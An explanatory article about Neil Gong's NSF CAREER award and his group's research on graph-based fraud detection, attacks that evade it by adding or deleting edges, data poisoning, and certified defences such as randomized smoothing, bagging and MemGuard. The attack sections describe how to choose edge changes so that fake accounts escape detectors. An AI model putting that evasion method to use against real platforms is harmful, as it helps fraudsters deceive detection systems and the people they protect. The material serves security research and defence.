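# Neil Zhenqiang Gong's NSF CAREER award and his research on machine-learning security

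## The 2018 award: what NSF funded and what was promised

Neil Zhenqiang Gong is a computer scientist at Duke University who studies the security of machine learning. In 2018, while he was an assistant professor at Iowa State University, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave him a CAREER award for a project called "Graph-Based Security Analytics: New Algorithms, Robustness under Adversarial Settings, and Robustness Enhancements". The award was for research on detecting malicious accounts, websites and machines in networks, and on making the detection methods hard to evade.

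CAREER awards go to untenured university faculty. According to Duke University's *Three Trinity Faculty Receive NSF Early Career Award* (2024), each award funds a specific project for five years, and recipients should use it to lay the groundwork for their later research and teaching. Gong's project therefore included a teaching plan as well as a research plan.

Gong held the grant first at Iowa State University and then at Duke. He moved in the summer of 2019, as he announced on his Iowa State web page. CPS-VO's *CAREER*, a project page on an NSF-linked website for researchers, gives the Iowa State period as 15 March 2018 to 31 August 2019. Duke University's *CAREER*, the university's entry for the grant, gives the Duke period as 1 March 2019 to 28 February 2026. The two periods overlap by six months, and Duke's begins before Gong arrived.

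The grant also lasted longer than Iowa State expected. Sager and Benda, announcing the award for Iowa State's College of Engineering, wrote that it would fund Gong's group for five years, through 2023. NSF may have allowed more time without adding money, as it often does, but Duke gives no reason for the 2026 end date. Neither Duke's entry nor the CPS-VO page includes the award amount or a report of the project's outcomes.

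Duke University's *NSF CAREER Award*, a list of faculty members who hold the award, places Gong under 2018. He won a separate early-career award from the Army Research Office in 2021, according to Pratt School of Engineering's *Gong Wins ARO Young Investigator Award to Secure Machine Learning* (2021).

### Fake accounts in a friendship graph

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. On a social network, each account can be a node and each friendship an edge. *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure* (Wang and Gong, 2019) introduces the problem with the example of a company that runs a social network, has confirmed some accounts as fake and others as genuine, and wants to label the rest.

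The friendships help because some are much easier to create than others. Someone who runs a thousand fake accounts can make them all friends with one another with almost no effort. Linking a fake account to a genuine one is harder, since the operator must persuade a real person to accept the request or take over that person's account. As a result, fake and genuine accounts each tend to connect with their own kind, a tendency researchers call homophily.

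Collective classification uses homophily for detection. It labels all the nodes of a graph together, whereas an ordinary classifier examines each account alone. The detector first gives every node a starting score based on what the company already knows. It then weights each edge by how strongly the two nodes it connects should resemble each other, and spreads the scores along the edges until they settle. The final scores determine the labels. Wang and Gong note that companies have used such methods against malware as well as fraudulent accounts.

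In the version that Wang and Gong analysed, confirmed fakes start at a positive score θ, confirmed genuine accounts start at −θ, and every other account starts at zero. All edges have the same weight, w. The detector then applies one rule to every account, over and over:

new score = starting score + w × (sum of the neighbours' current scores)

An account whose final score is below zero passes as genuine.

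For example, suppose θ is 0.5, w is 0.1, and an unlabelled account has three friends, two confirmed as fake and one confirmed as genuine. After one round, the account's score is 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5) = 0.05. The detector flags the account because the score is positive. Further rounds hardly change the score if the three friends have no other links.

Sager and Benda instead describe a malicious profile as a lone point on the graph, because no friendships lead to it, and quote Gong describing an infected machine as separate from the others. Collective classification could not use this isolation, though it may well be suspicious. An unlabelled account with no friends receives nothing from other accounts, so it keeps its starting score of zero whether it is fake or not.

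The method is weak because general-purpose graph algorithms assume that the edges are reliable, and an attacker can change them. Suppose the owner of the flagged account hijacks two confirmed genuine accounts and befriends them. The flagged account's score after one round becomes 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5), or −0.05, and it passes as genuine even though its behaviour hasn't changed apart from the two new friendships. Gong told Sager and Benda that security researchers often face "a determined hacker who can adjust their attacks to our defenses". A detector that works well on last month's data may therefore fail as soon as its targets learn how it works.

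### The three research aims

The project abstract, which CPS-VO reproduces, divides the research into three parts: better detection algorithms, a model of the attacks on them, and defences against evasion.

The detection work was to combine two existing families of collective classification methods. In random-walk methods, each node repeatedly divides its score among its neighbours in proportion to the edge weights and adds up the shares it receives. Loopy belief propagation models the whole graph as a Markov random field, a probability model in which the labels of connected nodes depend on each other. Nodes then pass messages along the edges to estimate how likely each one is to be malicious. According to Wang and Gong, belief propagation has detected malicious nodes more accurately than random walks, but it may not converge on graphs with loops, and it has to store messages for every edge,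 which makes it impractical on very large graphs.

Gong planned to join the two through "local rules", formulas that a detector can apply to one node and its immediate neighbours to model the chance that they are malicious together. The team also intended to relax the assumption of strong homophily. In the hijacking example, the friendships that the attacker adds are exactly the ones that join nodes with different labels. A detector that assumes every edge joins nodes with the same label will draw the wrong conclusion from them, but one that models the relationship between neighbours more closely might not.

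The team proposed to model attacks by describing what attackers want, what they can do and what each evasive move costs them. Those moves include creating nodes, creating edges and generating network activity. The team would then measure how different goals, capabilities and amounts of evasion affect a detector's performance. Including cost is important because almost any detector fails against an attacker who can rewrite the entire graph, so showing that evasion is possible is not very informative. It is more useful to know whether an attacker can escape by adding a few links among accounts they already own, or must first break into hundreds of other people's accounts. In the abstract, the team also promised measures of robustness that researchers could use to compare detectors.

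To defend against these attacks, the team would first develop link-prediction algorithms and similarity measures that attackers could not easily fool, and use them to identify evasion. Link prediction uses the rest of a graph to estimate how likely two nodes are to be connected, so an attacker may have planted a friendship that it rates as very unlikely. The team would then limit the damage by adding noise to the graph in ways that confound attacks. The abstract doesn't include the reason for adding noise, but it is probably that an attacker chooses edges to suit one particular graph, and random changes to that graph make the effect of those edges harder to predict.

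Gong planned to test the algorithms and measures on four kinds of data: malicious users in social networks, malicious addresses on the web, malicious domains hidden in domain name system redirects, and malicious orders in an online marketplace. These differ in what a node represents and in how hard it is for an attacker to add an edge, so good results on all four would have been stronger evidence than good results on social networks alone. The plan covers only graphs, not data privacy or language models, which Gong worked on later.

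### Datasets, courses and school programmes

The team promised to create datasets for graph-based security research and share them with companies and other researchers, along with software for its algorithms and robustness measures. Undergraduate and graduate students would take part in the research. Gong would use the problems and data in an existing course on data-driven security and in a new graduate seminar on collective classification. The plan also included a summer programme and a cybersecurity competition for school pupils, both about detecting malicious actors in networks.

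Some of this material reached the classroom. Gong teaches random walks, belief propagation and newer neural-network methods for labelling nodes in *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-based Methods*, a set of Duke lecture slides. He then asks students to imagine themselves as a malicious user on Facebook, and covers what such a user might know about the detector and how they could respond, such as by editing a profile to look ordinary, buying followers or unfollowing other accounts. This closely matches the award's plan for modelling attacks. But the slides are undated and do not mention the award, so they do not establish that the promised graduate seminar took place. The abstract and the Iowa State announcement show only what Gong intended in 2018 for the school programme and the competition.

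### How to tie a paper to the grant

NSF requires researchers to acknowledge its support in their publications, and they normally give the grant number. These acknowledgements are therefore the usual evidence that a grant helped fund a paper. A matching subject is weaker evidence, because researchers often hold several grants on related subjects. Matching dates are weaker still in Gong's case. Duke University's list of his grants, *Neil Gong*, shows that the CAREER award overlapped with NSF projects on federated learning, recommender systems and prompt injection, among others.

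It is hard to tell which grant number belongs to the CAREER award. The number field on the CPS-VO page is blank, and Duke's entry for the grant lists no number. On his Iowa State University page, Gong thanks NSF for two awards, CNS-1750198 and CNS-1801584, without saying which is which. The numbers changed after Gong moved to Duke. Writing there in 2019, Wang and Gong thank NSF for grants 1937787 and 1937786.

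One of the Duke numbers, 1937786, is probably the grant Duke lists as "Towards Building Robust Machine Learning Systems", which Gong held alongside the CAREER award. Grantome, a website that copies public grant records, lists 1937786 as a $400,000 grant to Duke with a budget period from July 2019 to July 2022. The entry gives no title or investigator, but its abstract fits. It is about evasion attacks, in which somebody makes small changes to an input so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The project was to study how such inputs differ from normal ones, build defences against them and develop ways of measuring a model's robustness. However, Duke has its grant running until 2024. If the match is right, 1937787 should be the CAREER award.

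The Iowa State numbers support the same conclusion, though less certainly. CPS-VO lists "Towards Robust Machine Learning Systems", a collaborative project of Hao Chen and Gong, under the number 1801751. NSF gives each university in such a collaboration its own number, and 1801584 is close enough to 1801751 to suggest that it was Iowa State's share of the project. If so, 1750198 would be the CAREER award.

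The CAREER award was probably 1750198 at Iowa State and 1937787 at Duke. Both identifications rest on elimination, not on a record that shows the number with the award's title. A paper that lists only one of these two numbers was probably supported by the CAREER award and not by the robust machine-learning grant.

Many cases are less clear, including Wang and Gong's paper on how an attacker can evade collective classification by changing a graph. This is almost word for word what Gong promised to investigate under the CAREER award, but it is also a study of evasion attacks on machine learning, the subject of the other grant. Wang and Gong acknowledge both grants in a single sentence but do not say how the costs were divided. Gong told Sager and Benda that the CAREER award would help fund his graduate student, but a student may work on several papers, so this does not show which ones the award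 paid for. The two grants' contributions therefore cannot be separated for papers that acknowledge both.

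## Detecting malicious accounts and evading the detectors, 2018 to 2019

Two of Gong's papers from this period correspond closely to the award's first two aims. In one, he and his co-authors improved collective classification. In the other, he and Binghui Wang worked out how to evade it. Both papers build on linearized loopy belief propagation (LinLBP), the method behind the update rule in the fake-account example. It is a simplified form of belief propagation that keeps one score for each node instead of messages for every edge. In matrix form, the final scores solve the equation

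p = q + (A ⊙ W)p

Here q lists the starting scores (θ, −θ or 0) and p lists the final scores. The matrix A has a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. Every entry of W is the edge weight w, which lies between 0 and 0.5. The operator ⊙ multiplies A and W entry by entry, so scores pass only between linked nodes.

Since p is on both sides of the equation, each node's score depends on its neighbours' scores, which depend on it in turn. Suppose θ is 0.5, w is 0.1, and an unlabelled node has one link, to a known malicious node. If x is the unlabelled node's score and m is the malicious node's, then x = 0.1m and m = 0.5 + 0.1x. Solving for x gives 0.05/0.99, or about +0.051, so LinLBP flags the node.

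If an attacker links the node to two known benign nodes that have no other links, each of those two has a score of −0.5 + 0.1x. The unlabelled node's score becomes x = −0.05 + 0.03x, so x is about −0.052 and the node escapes detection.

A labelled node's influence falls quickly with distance. A node k steps away contributes its starting score multiplied by w to the power k, once for every route of that length. With w at 0.1, a friend of a friend counts a tenth as much as a friend. An attacker who wants to change one account's label therefore gains most by changing that account's own links.

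### Learning which edges to trust

LinLBP gives the attacker's two new edges the same weight as the original one. In *Graph-based Security and Privacy Analytics via Collective Classification* (2018), Wang, Jia and Gong tried to learn a separate weight for each edge. The weight should be large if the two nodes have the same label and small or negative if they don't. The only NSF grant they acknowledge is CNS-1750198, which was probably the CAREER award. They also thank the retailer JD.com for a research gift.

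Some earlier detectors also learned weights, but only once, before spreading scores. Íntegro, for example, predicts which genuine users have befriended a fake account and reduces the weight of all of those users' edges, including those to other genuine users. On a network like Twitter, where many genuine users have links to fake accounts, this discards a lot of useful information.

Wang and colleagues wanted weights that met two goals. The final scores of labelled nodes should be close to their true labels, and each weight should agree with the scores at either end of its edge. They combined the goals in one objective:

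minimise ½ Σ (p_l − y_l)² − λ Σ p_u p_v w_uv

The first sum covers the labelled nodes, where y_l is +1 for a malicious node and −1 for a benign one. The second covers the edges. The product p_u p_v is positive when two linked nodes have scores of the same sign, so a positive weight on their edge reduces the total. The number λ sets the balance between the two sums.

Minimising this directly is impractical because every score depends on every weight. To adjust a single weight, the detector would have to solve a system with one equation per node, then repeat this for each edge. Instead, the method alternates between spreading the scores for one round using the current weights and adjusting the weights slightly using the current scores. It stops when the scores have almost settled, or after 15 rounds.

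For an edge between two unlabelled nodes, the weight adjustment is the product of their scores, λ and the learning rate. With the Twitter settings (λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 1), scores of 0.5 and −0.4 lower the weight by 0.02. If the scores keep opposite signs, the weight can drop below zero, and a malicious-looking neighbour then makes a node look more benign. This partly meets the award's aim of relaxing the assumption that linked nodes are alike.

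Wang and colleagues tested the method on four datasets:

- a Twitter graph of 42 million users, in which suspended accounts counted as fake
- a graph of 3.5 million users of Sina Weibo, a Chinese social network, with 1,980 manually labelled accounts
- a Yelp graph of users, restaurants and reviews, in which the reviews that Yelp had filtered out counted as fake
- a Google+ graph of 5.7 million users, on which the task was to infer the cities where people had lived.

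The Google+ task is an attack on privacy, not a form of fraud detection, but it uses the same calculation.

They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious node gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. These are the results when links have no direction:

| Dataset | Best random-walk method | Best earlier belief-propagation method | Method of Wang and colleagues |
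|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Sina Weibo | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Yelp | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Google+ | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The method improved on the earlier ones on every dataset, but its rankings were still far from perfect. Yelp was the hardest dataset, probably because its nodes have only about three edges each, which leaves little to learn from.

A version of the method for directed graphs also uses one-way links, in which a Twitter or Weibo user follows someone who doesn't follow them back. The detector counts a one-way follower only if that follower looks benign, since a fake account can follow anybody. The directed version reached 0.78 on Twitter and 0.85 on Weibo, compared with 0.72 and 0.80 for an earlier directed method. Using the direction of links therefore helped about as much as learning their weights.

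The researchers also ranked all of the unlabelled Weibo users and manually checked 1,000 from the top 100,000. They judged 94.9% to be fake or compromised. An earlier study found 92.0% when it checked the older directed method, but the comparison is loose because the two checks were separate. Over half of the sample were spammers or compromised accounts that Weibo hadn't suspended. The method was two to three times slower than earlier ones, but took less than three hours on Twitter's 1.5 billion edges.

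None of these tests included an attacker working against the detector. The team flipped some training labels at random, and the directed version lost little accuracy until about 30% of the labels were wrong. An attacker would choose changes deliberately, and Wang and colleagues left that problem for later work.

### Choosing which edges to change

Wang and Gong studied detection from the attacker's side. Their attacker controls some malicious nodes, chooses some of these as targets, and wants the detector to label them benign at the lowest possible cost.

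They divided the attacker's knowledge into three parts: the detector's parameters (θ and w), its training set of labelled nodes, and the graph. An insider might know all three, while an outsider can guess the parameters, assemble a substitute training set from their own accounts and others that look genuine, and collect part of the graph with a web crawler.

The attack is an optimisation problem:

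minimise Σ B_uv C_uv

subject to every target getting a benign label and no node having more than K changed edges. B_uv is 1 if the attacker changes the connection between nodes u and v, by adding a missing edge or deleting an existing one, and 0 otherwise. C_uv is the cost of that change.

An exact solution is out of reach. The Twitter graph in this study has 21 million nodes, which makes about 227 trillion pairs, each with its own yes-or-no decision. Wang and Gong therefore simplified the problem in four ways:

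- They considered only pairs that include at least one target, since changing links between strangers' accounts is usually expensive.
- They let each B_uv take any value between 0 and 1, and rounded it afterwards.
- They replaced the requirement that every target escape with a penalty, λ times the sum of the targets' scores, which they added to the total cost.
- They used the scores from the current round instead of waiting for the final ones, and alternated between updating the scores and updating the edges. Wang, Jia and Gong had used the same shortcut to learn weights.

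The attacker benefits from adding a link to a node with a negative score, or deleting a link to a neighbour with a positive score, if λ × w × the size of the score exceeds the cost of the change. In the experiments w was 0.01, and when all changes cost 1, λ was 1,000, so the score had to be below −0.1 to add a link and above +0.1 to delete one. The limit K then kept only the most useful changes for each target.

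### How well the attack worked

By default, the attacker had full knowledge and could change up to 20 edges for each of 100 targets, with every change weighted equally. The targets formed a connected group. The detector caught all of them before the attack. Afterwards, its false negative rate, the share of targets that it labelled benign, was 0.94 on a Facebook graph, 0.88 on a Twitter graph, 1.00 on a graph of Enron emails and 0.99 on a graph of the review site Epinions.

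Much of this came from choosing the edges carefully. Changing the same number of edges at random gave a false negative rate of only 0.02 on both Facebook and Twitter. A simple strategy, dropping malicious friends and then befriending random benign accounts, reached 0.43 on both.

The attacker didn't need full knowledge either. On Epinions, an attacker who guessed a weight of 0.5 when the true one was 0.01 still achieved 0.88, so keeping the parameters secret would have given little protection. Knowing only 20% of the benign nodes worked almost as well as knowing the whole graph.

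The Facebook, Enron and Epinions graphs contained no known malicious nodes, so Wang and Gong copied each graph, labeled the copy malicious, and joined the two with 10,000 random edges. Real fraudsters' networks are unlikely to be exact copies of their victims' networks, and this setup makes detection unusually easy. On a Facebook graph built the same way, Wang and colleagues had achieved a perfect AUC of 1 with the method that reached only 0.73 on Twitter.

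Twitter is the better test because its malicious nodes were accounts the company had suspended. Even there, the initial false negative rate of 0 covers only the 100 targets, so it doesn't show that LinLBP separated fake accounts from genuine ones well across the network. In the weight-learning experiments, LinLBP's AUC on Twitter's mutual links was just 0.64.

The costs were also simulated. Equal costs favor the attacker, because befriending a stranger costs no more than linking two accounts the attacker already owns. In a more realistic scenario, a change cost 1 between the attacker's own accounts, 10 if it involved one of 100 compromised genuine accounts, and 100 if it involved any other genuine account. The false negative rate fell to 0.68 on Facebook but only to 0.85 on Twitter.

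The Twitter attack in this scenario changed 1,969 edges at a total cost of 29,800, or about 15 each. Because this average is above 10, some of the changes must have involved genuine accounts that the attacker did not control, and the total implies more than 100 such changes. One aim in the award's abstract was to measure how much effort evasion takes. On these figures, hiding most of 100 fake accounts took 100 stolen accounts and the cooperation of quite a few strangers. Wang and Gong did not have real prices, so the figures do not show whether that is expensive.

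#### Comparison with Nettack

Earlier attacks on graphs mostly targeted graph neural networks, which compute each node's features from those of its neighbours and learn from examples how to combine them. Nettack was designed to fool one widely used type, the graph convolutional network. Wang and Gong ran both attacks on Facebook with the same number of changes per target, and measured the false negative rates of six detectors:

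| Detector | No attack | Nettack | Attack of Wang and Gong |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinLBP | 0 | 0.22 | 0.94 |
| Joint weight learning | 0 | 0.13 | 0.93 |
| Standard belief propagation | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| Random walk | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| LINE (learns node features from links) | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Graph convolutional network | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.54 |

Each attack did best against the kind of detector it was built for. The new attack transferred well to other collective classification methods but less well to the graph convolutional network, where Nettack remained stronger. The new attack was also much faster, taking 10 seconds compared with Nettack's 9 hours. Nettack was too slow to run on the other three graphs, so the two were compared on only one graph, with synthetic fakes. Nettack was also at a disadvantage because it may only make changes that keep the distribution of nodes' link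 counts similar, which makes the changes harder to notice.

Joint weight learning was designed to discount misleading links but gave almost no protection, probably in part because of its consistency term. Once the attacker's new links push a target's score below zero, the target appears to match its new benign friends, so the method strengthens those links and weakens the ones to known malicious accounts. Learning weights from the scores helps with links that are misleading by accident, but an attacker who controls the scores can also influence the weights.

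Wang and Gong left defences to future work and suggested two approaches. One was to design classifiers that are harder to mislead, which Gong later pursued through certified defences for graphs. The other was to train a second classifier to recognise altered edges, although an attacker could learn to evade that too. On Facebook, the attack lowered the targets' average clustering coefficient, a measure of how often a node's friends are also friends with each other, from 0.540 to 0.492, but a drop that small would be hard to use as evidence against any single account.

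### Robustness under realistic constraints

Later researchers have questioned how freely these attackers could act in practice. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) includes the objection that a real adversary may not be able to rewrite arbitrary edges, though it treats robustness as essential in fraud and security. In *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, Choi, Kim and Whang (2024) argue that creating new accounts is more feasible than altering existing connections, because altering them requires privileged access, so they modelled gangs that hide their members by adding new nodes.

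Tighter limits on the attacker don't reliably protect the detector. In *RoBCtrl*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested graph neural networks that detect social media bots against an attacker who controlled a limited set of accounts and did not know the detector's design. The drop in accuracy ranged from less than 1 percentage point to almost 50, depending on the detector and the dataset, so a single figure for the robustness of graph-based bot detection would mean little.

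Bots that run on language models may not need to alter a graph if they can build a convincing one from the start. In the simulated bot network of *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026), graph-based detectors had F1 scores of 60–70%, compared with 85–95% on traditional datasets. (F1 combines the share of bots that a detector finds with the share of its alerts that are correct.) Because the bots and their network were simulated, the scores point to a possible future risk rather than how well detectors catch current bots.

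*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) re-evaluated seven attacks, including Nettack, in more than 453,000 experiments on general-purpose graphs. The choice of targets and the training of the detector strongly changed how effective the attacks looked. Earlier studies had often tested too few nodes with many links, which were harder to attack. That difficulty fits Wang and Gong's finding that their attack was weakest on Facebook, the most densely connected of their four graphs.

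In the same benchmark, Nettack was allowed to change one edge per target on Cora, a graph of scientific papers. It fooled an ordinary graph convolutional network on 29.6% of targets, but only 6.8% against GNNGuard, which gives less weight to links between dissimilar nodes. However, Ngo and colleagues did not test attacks designed to get around each defence, which can do far more damage.

In *When Is a Relation Worth Trusting?*, Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim (2026) assumed an attacker who knows the detector. They also assigned a separate difficulty to creating each type of link, because a fraudster can review a popular product with almost no effort, while reusing an old, trusted account is hard. They compared each graph-based detector with a similar model that ignores the graph. Under attack, the graph-based detector did worse in 58 of 90 combinations of dataset, model and attack scenario.

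On a dataset of Yelp reviews, for example, a detector similar to GNNGuard had an AUC of 0.917 without an attack and 0.169 when links that reveal a reviewer's identity were easy to manipulate. A simple neural network that ignored the links stayed at 0.836. When those links were hard to manipulate, the graph-based detector kept an AUC of 0.850, even against an attacker with ten times the budget. Whether the graph is worth using can therefore depend on how hard its links are to manipulate.

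The detector was particularly weak on isolated accounts, because a single new link can determine all the information it gets from an account's neighbours. One remedy is to ignore a type of link for accounts whose number of such links falls below a low threshold. This improved accuracy under attack on only 2 of the 17 link types tested on real data, and only while the attacker couldn't afford enough links to pass the threshold. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim, like Wang and Gong, assumed the attacker's costs instead of measuring them, and they advise platforms that don't know these costs to leave the graph out of detection.

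Many researchers now defend detectors with adversarial training, in which the model learns from graphs that have been attacked. Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, found that adversarial training consistently made money-laundering detectors more robust to rerouted transactions. *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2026) reports similar gains for detectors of attacks on computer networks, though none of those detectors caught every attack.

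Even if a defense improves a detector, using the graph may not be justified. In the scenario where identity links are easy to manipulate, adversarial training raised the AUC of one of Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim's Yelp detectors from 0.043 to 0.679, well below the 0.836 of the network that didn't use the links.

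## Provable defences, data poisoning and privacy, 2019 to 2025

The award's third aim was to make graph-based detectors harder to evade, partly by adding noise to the graph. Gong's group later proved that such noise can limit what an attacker achieves. Most defences have no such proof and have only withstood the attacks tried against them. A certified defence comes with a proof that its answer cannot change as long as the attacker's changes stay within a stated size. The proof is more useful when that size is larger, since a guarantee against two altered friendships does not cover a fraudster who alters twenty.

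### Randomized smoothing on a graph

The group's method was randomized smoothing, which runs an ordinary algorithm on many randomly altered copies of an input and takes the majority answer. Gong and his student Xiaoyu Cao had published an early version for neural networks in 2017, without a proof. Other researchers then proved guarantees for continuous noise, such as small changes to the brightness of pixels. That kind of noise doesn't suit a graph, because an edge either exists or doesn't.

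Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) flipped edges instead, in *Certified Robustness of Community Detection against Adversarial Structural Perturbation via Randomized Smoothing*. Community detection divides a graph into groups with many links inside each group and few between groups. As in attacks on fake-account detection, the attacker adds and deletes edges. A splitting attack separates nodes that belong to the same community, and a merging attack puts nodes from different communities in the same one.

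The method has five steps:

1. Choose a set of nodes to protect, and ask whether the community detection algorithm puts them all in the same community.
2. Make a noisy copy of the graph. Each pair of nodes stays as it is, linked or unlinked, with probability β, and switches with probability 1 − β. The default β was 0.7.
3. Run the algorithm on the copy and record the answer, yes or no. Repeat this for 10,000 copies.
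4. Take the majority answer, and calculate a lower bound on the probability that a new noisy copy would give the same one. The bound allows for luck in the sampling and holds with 99.9% confidence.
5. Find the largest number of edge changes that cannot bring this probability down to one half, whichever edges the attacker chooses. This is the certified perturbation size.

The fifth step works because the noise makes the original graph and the attacked graph hard to tell apart. Suppose the attacker changes whether one pair of nodes is connected. The changed state appears in 30% of noisy copies of the original graph and 70% of noisy copies of the attacked one. The noise affects every other pair the same way in both cases, so the attack makes any particular noisy graph at most 7/3 times as likely as before.

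If the lower bound is 0.95, one change can at worst raise the minority answer's share of copies from 5% to 5% × 7/3, or about 12%, leaving the majority with 88%. With more changes, the worst case is that the minority copies are exactly the ones the attack makes most likely. The majority's guaranteed share then falls to 73% after two changes, 60% after three and 53% after four. A fifth change could reverse the answer, so the certified size is four.

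Jia and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger size with this noise without assumptions about the community detection algorithm. Their guarantee makes no such assumptions, so it applies to any community detection algorithm, but it can understate how robust a particular one is.

### Certified sizes and real attacks

The team tested the method with the popular Louvain algorithm on three graphs: emails among 1,005 members of a research institution, 317,080 computer scientists linked by joint papers, and 334,863 Amazon products linked when customers often bought them together. They measured certified accuracy, the share of node sets for which the smoothed answer was correct and the certified size was at least a given number of edges.

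They plotted these accuracies as curves and did not list the values. More noise lowered the accuracy when there was no attack, but made it decline more slowly as the number of changed edges grew. Larger sets of nodes were harder to protect against splitting and easier to protect against merging, because one stray node is enough to break up a group.

The formula also limits the certified size. Even if all 10,000 copies give the same answer, the lower bound is only about 0.9993, which certifies 14 edge changes at the default noise level. Ten times as many copies would raise the limit to only 21, and each copy requires another run of the algorithm.

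A certificate has to cover all of the attacker's changes together. Wang and Gong's attacker changed 1,969 edges in one Twitter experiment, and 14 is less than 1% of that. The comparison is rough because the two tasks differ, but a smoothed detector that can certify at most 14 edge changes would offer no guarantee against an attack of that scale.

In their experiments, Jia and colleagues also let the attacker change only the edges among 100 randomly chosen nodes in each graph, which makes 4,950 possible pairs. They presumably added noise only to those pairs too, because switching 30% of all pairs in the graph of computer scientists would create about 15 billion false edges, compared with about 1 million real ones. If the noise was limited in this way, the certificates do not cover new links to outsiders, which were the most useful move in the fake-account example.

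The method answers a yes-or-no question about a chosen set of nodes, and Jia and colleagues had only a tentative proposal for turning such answers into a full list of communities. They also noted that changing enough edges may change the true communities, so a very large certified size would not always be desirable.

This still closely matches the award's plan to confound attacks with noise. The team thanked NSF for grants 1937787 and 1937786, which are probably the CAREER award and the robust machine-learning grant.

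### Voting against poisoned training data

Smoothing protects a model from changes to its input. In data poisoning, the attacker instead corrupts the examples the model learns from, so that the model makes mistakes on unaltered inputs. This is a risk wherever training data comes from users.

In *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) proved a guarantee of robustness to data poisoning for bagging, a method from the 1990s. Bagging draws many small random subsamples of the training data, each with k examples drawn with replacement. It trains a separate model on each subsample and combines their predictions by vote.

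A few corrupted records have little effect because most subsamples don't include them. The MNIST dataset, for example, has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. If an attacker corrupts 100 of them and each subsample has 100 images, about 85% of the subsamples contain no corrupted images. Even if the attacker controls the other 15% of votes, they cannot change a clear majority.

For an attacker who modifies r of the n training examples, the prediction cannot change as long as

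2 × [1 − (1 − r/n)^k] < p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is a lower bound on the winning label's share of the vote and p₂ an upper bound on the runner-up's. The expression in square brackets is the share of subsamples with at least one modified example. It is doubled because each corrupted vote can move from the winner to the runner-up. The full theorem includes a tiny rounding term. In the MNIST example, the winner is safe if it leads by more than 31 percentage points. With 90% of the vote against 10%, it would be safe against 305 modified images.

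Using 1,000 models, Jia and colleagues achieved a certified accuracy of 91.1% on MNIST with 100 poisoned examples. This means the models' vote will label at least that share of the test images correctly even if an attacker changes, deletes or inserts up to 100 training images. The calculation has at most a 0.1% chance of producing a wrong certificate. But 100 images are only 0.17% of the training data, and an attacker who can open accounts freely might contribute far more.

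Larger subsamples produce more accurate models but are more likely to include a poisoned example. On CIFAR10, a dataset of 50,000 small colour photographs, the default was 500 images per subsample. At that size, the formula cannot certify a prediction against more than 69 modified images, even if the vote is unanimous, because with more than 69 the attacker may control half of the models.

The team could reduce the subsamples to 100 images by starting from a network already trained to recognise objects in a much larger collection of photographs. This raised certified accuracy considerably, but the proof then assumes that nobody has poisoned the earlier network.

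Jia and colleagues compared bagging with older certified defences on a version of MNIST that contains only the digits 1 and 7. With 50 of the 13,007 training examples poisoned, bagging had a certified accuracy of 96.95% and the older methods had 0%. The 0% means that the older methods' proofs guaranteed nothing at that level of poisoning, not that an attack would have defeated them.

One reason is that some of those proofs were for a different kind of attack, in which the total number of altered pixels and labels is limited. An attacker who replaces one whole image may alter 785 of them. When Jia and colleagues convert the guarantees into whole images, a guarantee that covers hundreds of scattered changes can therefore fail to cover even one replaced image.

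The bagging certificate also considers each prediction separately, as if the attacker could poison a different set of records for every test image, whereas a real attacker has to choose one set. In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) calculated the largest number of predictions that a single attack could change. They also replaced the random subsamples with ones chosen by a fixed hash function, which limits how many models any one record can influence, and found that this strengthened the guarantee with almost no drawback.

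### MemGuard and the attacker's classifier

Gong's group also studied attacks on the privacy of training data. One such attack, membership inference, tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training set. If a diagnostic model was trained on patients with a disease, finding that someone's record was in the training set can reveal that they have the disease.

The attack is possible because models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. A typical classifier returns a confidence score for each possible label. The attacker trains a second classifier to recognise the scores that training examples usually receive. The attacker gets examples of these scores from an imitation of the target model that they build themselves, so they know which records were used to train it.

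*MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) makes small, carefully chosen changes to a model's scores to fool the attacker's classifier, which can be fooled this way like any other. The defender trains their own membership classifier, because noise that fools it will often fool the attacker's too. For each query, MemGuard searches for the smallest change to the scores that makes the defender's classifier put the chance of membership at about 50%. The highest-scoring label must stay the same, and the scores must still add up to 1.

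The model's owner also sets a limit on the average distortion, measured by adding up the sizes of the changes to the scores. If the noise changes scores of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 to 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, the distortion is 0.60. With a limit of 0.30, MemGuard adds that noise with a probability of one half. It always returns the same scores for the same query, because an attacker who saw both versions could work out which was genuine.

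Jia and colleagues tested MemGuard on records of places that people had visited (Location), Texas hospital records (Texas100) and images of tissue from cancer patients (CH-MNIST). Without a defence, the strongest attack on Location was right 81.1% of the time. When MemGuard added an average distortion of about 0.8, out of a possible 2, the accuracy of every attack they tried fell to 50%, no better than guessing. A rival defence that combined several models also reduced attack accuracy to 50% on Location, but it changed 56.3% of the predicted labels, while MemGuard changed none.

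Two of the attacks took the defence into account. In one, the attacker trained on scores with MemGuard's noise already added. In the other, the attacker rounded each score to one decimal place to remove small changes. Both still relied on a neural network to interpret the scores, which turned out to be the evaluation's weak point.

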